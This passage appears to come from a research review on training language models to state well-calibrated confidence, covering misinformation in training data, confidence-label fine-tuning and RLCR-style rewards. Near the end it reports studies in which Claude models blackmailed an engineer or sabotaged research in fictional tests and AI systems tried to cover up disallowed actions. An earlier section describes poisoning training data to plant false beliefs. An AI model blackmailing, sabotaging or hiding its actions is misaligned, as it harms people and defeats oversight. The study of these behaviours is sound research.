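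Models can also learn to rely too heavily on annotations that are usually correct. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions with reliable annotations pointing to the right option. When an annotation pointed to a wrong option instead, the models almost always chose it, even though they got 72% to 78% of the questions right without annotations. The more reliable the annotations were in training, the more the models depended on them. Anyone who can insert a trusted annotation into a prompt could therefore mislead such a model.

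### From false answers to false decisions

Most of these experiments judge a model by its answers to questions about the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested whether false claims affect a model's decisions. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on the true statements. Each model then played a game with eight city cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted its answers.

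With 1,000 false statements per country, the models favored the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. This may be partly because the training statements were short and repetitive. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents make a false belief spread much further into related tasks, so these figures probably understate the effect varied misinformation could have.

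Training on false statements could also change a model's decisions even when its answers stayed correct. In a version with 500 false statements, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The training caused other errors too. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, a drop more than twice as large as the rise in choices of the false capital.

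Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage. Further training that left out the false statements didn't remove them from the model's answers. Training on the true statements did, but in one experiment the repaired models got 10.8% of games right, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models that had never seen the false statements got 88.4% after the same extra training. The repaired models rarely chose the false capital, and their yes-or-no answers were close to random, so this looks more like damage to a skill than a hidden false belief. When the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, as the web usually does, the models kept most of the skill and got 82.7% right.

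The same paper includes a more realistic case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the unrelated text.

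Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a check for the false number would have missed the other 8. In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" still produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong figure and the right legal wording never produced it. A filter that checks numbers against official records could therefore pass text that trains a model to make the false claim.

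### Labelling bad text or removing it

The experiments give some support to labelling unreliable text, but they favor removing documents that developers already know are false. Warnings did little against plausible falsehoods, which most need them. The first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment came close to a direct comparison of labelling and removal. Their model did slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions than on aliases with no definition, even though a tag perfectly identified which definitions to ignore. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, later training without the false statements didn't undo their effect, so it is better to remove such statements before training than to rely on later training to correct them.

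Correcting a false document may work better than leaving it out. In the bushfire study, the researchers also asked how many people police had charged and checked whether the answer fell above or below two thresholds. The model was wrong in 86 of 96 cases after training on the false posts, 68 after unrelated text and 48 after the corrected posts. Leaving the posts out avoided some errors but couldn't teach the model the right figure. This result comes from one claim and one model, and writing corrections for a whole corpus would be expensive, but developers could start with the most widespread myths.

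Labels make more sense for sources of mixed quality, where nobody has checked each document. Dropping a forum that is right 80% of the time would lose a lot of accurate text. With a consistent source label, such as a web address, the model could learn how reliable the forum is. But it would learn this from how often the forum agrees with other documents, so labels would help least where most of the corpus shares the same mistake. Developers would also need to stop users and website owners from forging the labels.

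It is unclear how far these results apply to full pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of documents about a single claim after pretraining, and did not try to include documents that contradicted it. A stray false page in a large corpus would have much less influence. But belief typically emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and a popular myth could easily appear on that many pages. Making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, since larger models believed the false claims at least as much as smaller ones.

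The evidence is mixed on whether the effect of source tags would carry over to large pretraining runs. The effect was just as strong when Krasheninnikov and colleagues merged the two training stages, which is closer to pretraining, where reliable and unreliable text arrive together. But it weakened as they increased the number of examples the model processed before each update, and large pretraining runs process a great many. Overall accuracy fell too, so the cause is unclear. Krestnikov trained models from scratch, but on artificial mathematics, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The finding that consistent errors are harder to filter out than random ones is therefore more likely than the 59% figure to carry over to commercial models.

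These experiments also measure which answers models favor, not their stated confidence. Even if a label made a model less likely to favor a claim, the model might still state it just as firmly.

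## Experiments: fine-tuning on examples of well-judged doubt

Developers can change how firmly a model states its claims by fine-tuning it on example answers that express the right amount of doubt. The right amount is hard to determine because it depends on how often that model answers similar questions correctly.

### From sampled answers to a training sentence

The basic method is to ask the model each question many times, measure how often it is right, write that rate into an example answer as the model's confidence, and fine-tune the model on thousands of such examples. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that expresses the confidence in words.

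1. The model answers 100 times. After software merges answers that differ only in punctuation or capitals, "Canberra" has 70 votes, "Sydney" 25 and "Melbourne" 5.
2. The developers convert these shares into probabilities of being right, using questions with known answers. If answers that the model gives about 70% of the time turn out to be right only 55% of the time, "Canberra" gets 55%.
3. They divide the scale into five equal bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". A probability of 55% falls in the middle band.
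4. They write the training answer: "Canberra (with medium confidence)".

The fine-tuning data can also include "Sydney (with very low confidence)", so that the model is trained on examples of doubtful answers. After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence along with a single answer, so nobody has to draw 100 samples each time.

Hager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, using exam questions (MMLU) and questions about social situations (SocialIQA). When they asked the original models for their confidence, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59. After training, it was between 0.63 and 0.78. Llama's confidence phrases had been close to meaningless on SocialIQA, where 68% of its answers in the lowest band were right and 65% in the highest. Without the second step, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA after training was 0.68 instead of 0.78.

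A simpler version skips the conversion and uses the share of samples that were right as the confidence, so the training answer becomes "Canberra. Confidence: 70%". But every answer to the question then gets the same number, so an example might also pair "Sydney" with 70%. The number is accurate on average, since 70% of the model's answers to the question are right, but it can't teach the model which of those answers to trust.

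### Why borrowed hedges fail

If developers skip the sampling and have experts write carefully hedged answers, the hedges will reflect what the experts know. For example, a historian might write "probably 1743, though I'd check". A model should express more confidence than that if the date appeared on a thousand pages of its training data, and much less if it never appeared.

Suppose a model is trained to predict experts' answers, and the experts hedge 30% of them for reasons unrelated to anything the model can detect. The model's best prediction is then to hedge 30% of the time whatever the question. It would learn the phrases and how often to use them, but its hedges wouldn't help a reader find the wrong answers.

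Even accurate labels can be hard to learn from. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared several sources for the confidence label. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers and predicts whether the answer will be right. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and put its confidence at 85. The researchers changed the 85 to the probe's 66 and left the rest of the text alone. (The right answer is Glasgow, so 66 was still too high.)

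They then fine-tuned on 10,000 such answers to TriviaQA questions and tested the result on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of the confidence label | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
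| Share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples that agreed with the answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe, averaged over the samples | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Nearly all the improvement came from changing the labels, since fine-tuning on the model's own stated confidence barely helped. Surprisingly, the probe's labels worked best even though sampling gave a closer estimate of the model's true accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels depend only on the model's internal state, which the model can learn to report. On their account, sampled accuracy also varies for reasons that don't show up in that state, so the model has to memorise that variation question by question. On MMLU, labelling with sampled accuracy raised the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.109, while the probe labels lowered it to 0.023.

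None of these labels solved the problem of consistent mistakes. When Qwen chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, its average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method. This kind of training seems to teach a model to doubt answers that vary, but a model that has thoroughly learned a popular myth will repeat it consistently.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

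The same mismatch between the examples and what the model knows affects ordinary fine-tuning, even when the examples don't mention confidence. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had already known. Stopping the training early avoided much of this loss of accuracy.

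In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that a model facing an unfamiliar question imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those answers were confident and specific, the model makes a confident, specific guess, but if they were "I don't know", it tends to give that answer.

Later work supports choosing examples to suit the model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that training a model on text it had generated and judged to be factual reduced hallucination more than training it on verified text.

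The format in which a model learns new facts can also affect how much it hallucinates. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught Claude models about their constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, using either documents or an assistant's replies to questions with the same information. The models trained on documents recalled more and hallucinated less. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the replies partly taught the models that the assistant makes things up on this topic. Developers should therefore probably add knowledge through documents, and use example answers to teach the model how to talk about what it already knows.

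### Learning from right and wrong answers

Sampling 100 answers to every question is expensive. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, need only one answer per question. The model answers, and the software reads the probability $\pi_i$ that it would state each confidence *i* from 0 to 100. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

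The loss is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of saying 90 and a 20% chance of saying 50. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.698. If it is right, the loss is 0.058. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper, which means that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. That chance can't be determined from a single question, but if the model is right on seven out of ten questions that look alike to it, training on all ten moves its stated confidence towards 70.

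Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other tests, calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. Average AUROC rose from 0.52–0.62 to 0.67–0.69. The gains were uneven, and Ministral's AUROC was still only 0.51 on StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated reasoning steps.

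They also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings, so one model can learn something useful about when another is likely to be wrong. But the AUROC of Llama's ratings was only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's.

ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number, which can therefore contradict a confidence stated earlier in the response. When Xi and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, calibration was almost as good as with their probe labels, and AUROC on the unfamiliar tests was better (0.815). However, about a fifth of the responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points. With probe labels, which replaced both numbers, this happened in 0.1% of such responses.

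*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) combines training in confidence with training in mathematics. A common way to improve reasoning is to sample solutions and fine-tune only on the right ones, so the model never sees its own failures. EpiCaR keeps the wrong solutions for a separate exercise in which the model reads a solution and states whether it is correct. The researchers repeated sampling and training three times on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Each table cell gives the figures before and after training.

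| Model | Accuracy, MATH | AUROC, MATH | Calibration error, MATH | Calibration error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3% → 3.3% | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% → 8.6% | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.30 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% → 14.4% | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.22 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 41.4% → 42.3% | 0.41 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.67 |
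| Qwen 3 4B | 40.7% → 43.5% | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.9% → 49.8% | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.36 |

All six models got better at telling their right solutions from their wrong ones. For Qwen 3 8B, training on right solutions alone gave nearly the same accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.71. However, calibration error rose for three of the six models on MATH and for three on GSM8K. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to answering "yes" when asked if its solution is correct, so a user who only reads the solution never sees it.

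### Hedged words and vaguer claims

People rarely attach percentages to what they say, so it matters whether training a model to give numerical confidence also improves the confidence it expresses in words. Li, Wu and colleagues asked their trained Llama model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model. When they asked it to express its uncertainty freely, it wrote things like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". Using GPT-4o's estimates of the confidence these phrases implied, the calibration error was 0.15, better than the original model's 0.19 but worse than the 0.11 for explicit numbers.

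A phrase like "fairly certain" has no fixed value, because readers interpret it differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe each hedge by the average and spread of its perceived confidence. Their system picks hedges that match a corrected confidence and rewrites the finished answer, without fine-tuning. However, language models supplied the perceived-confidence values, so they may not match what people understand.

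Another option is to make a less precise claim that is more likely to be true. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common answer, they add similar ones to form larger sets, and a language model writes a claim that covers each set. If a model's answers to "What is the largest US city?" include Los Angeles and New York, the claim might become "a coastal city". They then use held-out questions to find how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy. "Conformal" refers to the statistical method behind this last step, which guarantees that accuracy on average over similar questions, not for any particular claim.

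One test question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Llama 3 8B's most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the less specific "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The answer was correct only when it was broadened to the whole of Ukraine.

On SimpleQA, these vaguer answers were right more often than GPT-4o's precise ones, and they also did better than having the model abstain when unsure. But the graders accepted any relevant claim consistent with the right answer, so a vague correct answer counted as much as an exact one. Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness separately and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Giving up detail for accuracy makes sense when a rough answer is useful, as it is for a traveller who needs to know the country, but it doesn't help someone filling in a form that asks for the city.

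The full procedure takes many calls to a language model, so Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewrites. The more certainty the researchers asked for, the vaguer and more accurate the fine-tuned model's claims in biographies became. The original model didn't follow the same instruction consistently.

### Too much hedging, too many refusals and lost accuracy

A model can learn to sound doubtful as a matter of style. EpiCaR's results on easy problems show signs of misplaced doubt. Qwen 3 1.7B got 79% of GSM8K right after training, so overstated confidence can account for at most 0.21 of its calibration error of 0.67, and the rest must come from understated confidence. The original model was already underconfident on these problems, and the training made it worse. Perhaps the model carried over a level of doubt suited to the harder MATH problems, though Llama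 3 1B had the opposite problem, remaining highly confident while getting about 3% right.

Xi and colleagues saw a milder version of the opposite problem. Their Qwen model got about 70% of its training questions right but only about 7% of SimpleQA. Probe labels cut its calibration error on SimpleQA to about a fifth, but the model was still far from well calibrated. Developers should therefore train on a mix of easy and hard questions and test on each separately, because an average could hide too much doubt on one and too little on the other.

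Refusals lose more information than hedges. Suppose developers use "I don't know" as the label for every question that the model gets right less than half the time. On 100 questions with a 40% chance of success each, a model that follows the labels avoids 60 errors but withholds 40 right answers. If it gave its answers with "40% confidence" instead, users could decide whether to rely on them. The model also has to guess whether a new question falls below the 50% threshold, so it will sometimes refuse questions it would nearly always get right. Moon's tests of answer formats showed that refusal can also depend more on the wording of the instructions than on the question. Anyone training a model to decline should report how often it declines questions that it could answer before the training.

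Training on confidence can also make the answers worse. In all four of Hager and colleagues' main comparisons, the trained model was less accurate than the original model when the original was asked to state its confidence. The loss ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points, and was largest for Llama on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. That is a large drop, though Hager and colleagues don't consider the losses notable.

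The wrong answers in the training data are a likely cause. If a model gives the right answer 90 times and a wrong one 10 times, the recipe can turn these into one example of each, which makes the rare mistake look as common as the right answer. In a test on a smaller model, Instruct-T5, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%. FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the questions, lost almost no accuracy.

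This drop in accuracy is avoidable. ConfTuner's loss applies only to the confidence, and EpiCaR never trains the model to write the wrong solutions. In Xi and colleagues' tests, neither ConfTuner nor probe labels reduced Qwen's accuracy.

### Do good examples change behavior more widely?

Most of these experiments test confidence on short questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a model would be equally careful in a long report. Anthropic has studied how far the effects of training spread, but it looked at conduct in general, not sourcing or calibration. Kutasov and colleagues compared how often Claude models trained on different kinds of text misbehaved in fictional situations where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer or sabotage research.

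Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the test lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did just as well without including any situations like those in the test. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of behavior tests than the models trained on near-copies of the test situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

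If calibration works the same way, examples that explain the doubt ("I recall two different dates for this treaty") might carry over to new tasks better than bare percentages. This is a guess that needs a direct test. Anthropic's own experience is also mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have engaged in unwanted behavior, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the test situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in them but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Calibration may be similarly narrow, so a developer who has trained a model to be calibrated on trivia should check its calibration on everything else.

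## Experiments: reinforcement learning that rewards calibration

In reinforcement learning, a model states its confidence in each answer and receives a higher reward for being confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong, whereas fine-tuning gives it examples of well-judged doubt to copy. Researchers have tried this on models of up to 30 billion parameters, mostly with trivia and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The training usually lowers calibration error a great deal on the subject it used. The gains are smaller on other subjects, and calibration can get worse on easy questions.

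### One training step

Damani and colleagues train their models with a version of GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. One step of their method, RLCR, goes like this:

1. The model writes 32 responses to a question. Each response contains some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Software compares each answer with the known right one.
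3. Each response earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that result. Responses also earn credit for putting all the parts in the right order.
4. The software subtracts the average reward of the 32 responses from each response's reward.
5. The optimiser makes the text of above-average responses more likely and the text of below-average responses less likely.

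The table works through the scoring for an imaginary group of four responses, leaving out the credit for format.

| Response | RLCR reward | Compared with the average | Same comparison, correctness-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 0.99 | +0.78 | +0.50 |
| Right, 50% confident | 0.75 | +0.54 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.81 | −1.02 | −0.50 |

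A correctness-only reward discourages both wrong responses equally, while RLCR discourages the confident one more than three times as strongly as the other. Training doesn't require labels for the right confidence, because over many questions the rewards favor stated confidence that matches how often the model is right. But training can reinforce only the confidence levels that the model happens to try.

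### What RLCR achieved

Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the model has to find among several irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of their 20,000 training questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and another, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They tested both models on HotpotQA questions with no paragraphs removed and on six datasets the models hadn't trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

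| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

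The correctness-only model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on almost every answer, so its confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. RLCR's confidence varied much more. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The second model in the table is as large as the one it judges, so adding it roughly doubles the compute needed for training and use. Even so, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than RLCR on unfamiliar subjects.

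RLCR changes the reward and also requires the model to write about its uncertainty. The change in reward matters more. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably leave the analysis out.

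In one of their examples, the question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (it was Annick Bricaud). The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and its output included a remark that he wasn't a well-known figure in the field. The lower confidence is an improvement, but the model still gave a name without good grounds for it.

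### Repeating the result

Other groups have since used RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, providing several independent comparisons with correctness-only training. These groups include Finlay and colleagues, who developed CALIBER; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The table covers models trained and tested on mathematics. Each cell gives the figure for the correctness-only reward, then the figure for RLCR. The tests differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

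| Study | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Command R7B | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Finlay and colleagues | North Mini Code, 30B | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
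| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.78 → 0.83 |

Calibration and discrimination improved every time, even though most of these researchers wanted to show that their own method was better. The results for accuracy are mixed. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found that RLCR ended up 9.9 percentage points less accurate than a model trained with the ordinary reward. They think the two goals interfere when the same network has to learn both. But Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same training problems, and found a gain of 1.2 points and a loss of 2.4 points, respectively. The details of the training therefore seem to matter a good deal, and the theorem that calibration does not reduce accuracy is not much help in predicting the result of a given run.

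Accuracy can also drop outside the training subject. After training on mathematics, Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model got 59.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the correctness-only reward and 42.8% with RLCR. Their smaller model had no such drop.

### Other ways to reward confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues apply the logarithmic score only to the confidence. Their model, Llama 3 8B, answers a TriviaQA question and then rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. Before training, it nearly always chose 8 or above. Training cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Asking the original model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agreed gave an error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82. That method needs many generations per question, while the trained model only has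 to write one number after its answer.

Wu and colleagues, who derived RLCR's formula from abstention thresholds, trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after correctness-only training, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but had an AUROC of only 0.71 when the researchers simply asked for its confidence. So a small model can learn to sort its own right answers from its wrong ones better than a much stronger model does without such training. The small model is still not more useful on these problems, because it fails most of them.

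Their earlier attempt, which stated a risk threshold in each training question, failed. The model refused to answer too often even when mistakes carried no penalty, and it still made errors when the threshold required certainty.

CALIBER has the model state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Finlay and colleagues argue that these are different quantities. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves this sort of problem, so they compare its early confidence with the share of its attempts at the question that were correct. After answering, it can assess that particular answer, so they compare its late confidence with whether the answer was correct. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, the target for early confidence is 60% in every attempt, while the target for late confidence is 100% in the six correct attempts and 0% in the other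 four.

On mathematics, this cut the smaller model's calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.09 for RLCR, and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. At 30 billion parameters the two methods were about equal. These figures are probably slightly inflated for every method, because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they reported results on. The tests on other subjects don't have this problem, and CALIBER had a lower calibration error than RLCR in all six of those comparisons. Swapping the two targets raised the error on every unfamiliar dataset, which supports the idea that each number needs its own target.

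### Does calibration transfer to other subjects?

The RLCR results follow a pattern that the averages don't show. The table lists the six unfamiliar datasets from hardest to easiest for the model trained on HotpotQA. Arrows separate the figures before and after training.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
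| GPQA (hard science) | 41.5% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.73 |

The remaining error is smallest on TriviaQA, where the model was right about as often as on HotpotQA, and largest on the hardest and easiest datasets, SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. On SimpleQA the model must still be overconfident, since only 12% of its answers are right and understated confidence can therefore account for at most 0.12 of the error. On CommonsenseQA it must be underconfident, since few of its answers are wrong and overstated confidence can therefore account for little of the error. The model seems to have learned a general level of doubt that suited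 its training questions and adjusted it too little for harder or easier ones.

Damani and colleagues warn that a low error on CommonsenseQA can be luck. The correctness-only model's error was 0.09 there because it was highly confident on every dataset and this one happened to be easy. The original model's perfect score may also be luck, but its confidence would still inform a user who asks easy questions better than RLCR's would. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had a milder problem with CommonsenseQA. Their training on trivia cut the calibration error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but barely changed it on CommonsenseQA, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29.

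A general lowering of confidence can't be the full explanation, though, because it wouldn't improve AUROC. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73 in one study and from 0.54 to 0.64 in the other, so some ability to recognise doubtful answers does seem to transfer. Little of it transfers to GPQA, where AUROC was 0.55 for RLCR and stayed at 0.585 for CALIBER's smaller model. CALIBER's low calibration error on GPQA (0.09) therefore shows that the model learned to state lower confidence on hard science questions, but not to tell which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

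Wu and colleagues took transfer further by training a small model only on mathematics and testing it on SimpleQA. They conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from knowledge. Training cut the model's calibration error from 0.82 to about 0.45, which they note is on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but that is still very high. The model got only 6% of the questions right, so its confidence probably averaged around 50%. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is more impressive, because the model knew hardly anything about the subject.

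Transfer between mathematics and programming is also uneven. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a model trained on code with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.17 on mathematics, almost as low as the 0.16 of a model trained on mathematics. The model trained on mathematics had an error of 0.23 on code, compared with 0.08 for the one trained on code. Correctness-only training produced larger errors in both transfers, 0.34 on mathematics and 0.32 on code.

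### Longer answers, conversations and new knowledge

There is less evidence about longer answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested models on questions with several right answers, such as which films a director made. A model trained only on single answers had a calibration error of 0.18 on these questions, compared with 0.53 for the original model and 0.11 for one trained on lists. AUROC improved less, from 0.60 for the original model to 0.66 after training on single answers. Training on lists raised it to 0.73.

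Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a written solution, grading only the final answer, and then used GPT-5 to judge the individual steps. Scoring each solution by its lowest confidence raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, and multiplying the confidences raised it to 0.74. This is the most encouraging result for long answers, because developers rarely have a grade for every claim. However, the steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another, so a wrong final answer means that at least one of them probably failed. The claims in a report on housing policy, for example, can be right or wrong independently, and there may be no final answer to check.

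The experiments above also score a single reply to each question. A model could state 40% confidence in its first answer and then rise to near certainty after a user agrees with it, and these tests wouldn't detect the change. They also don't show whether a model revises its confidence properly when later training or a web search changes what it knows. A model's abilities do change during reinforcement learning, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that this constant adjustment may be one reason RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier.

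### Why confidence bunches at a few values

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, and confidence levels clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but the clustering persisted. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

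The cause lies in how the optimiser learns. For a given answer, the push towards stating confidence level *i* is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that level now, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the levels it states. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "30%" in one. Saying "30%" is clearly better, with an average penalty of 0.21 instead of 0.63. But because the model so rarely tries it, the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model said "30%" half the time, the push would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as strong.

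Fan and colleagues counted the usable confidence cut-offs that a user could choose from when accepting only the model's most confident answers. On mathematics, RLCR training reduced the number from 34 to 15.

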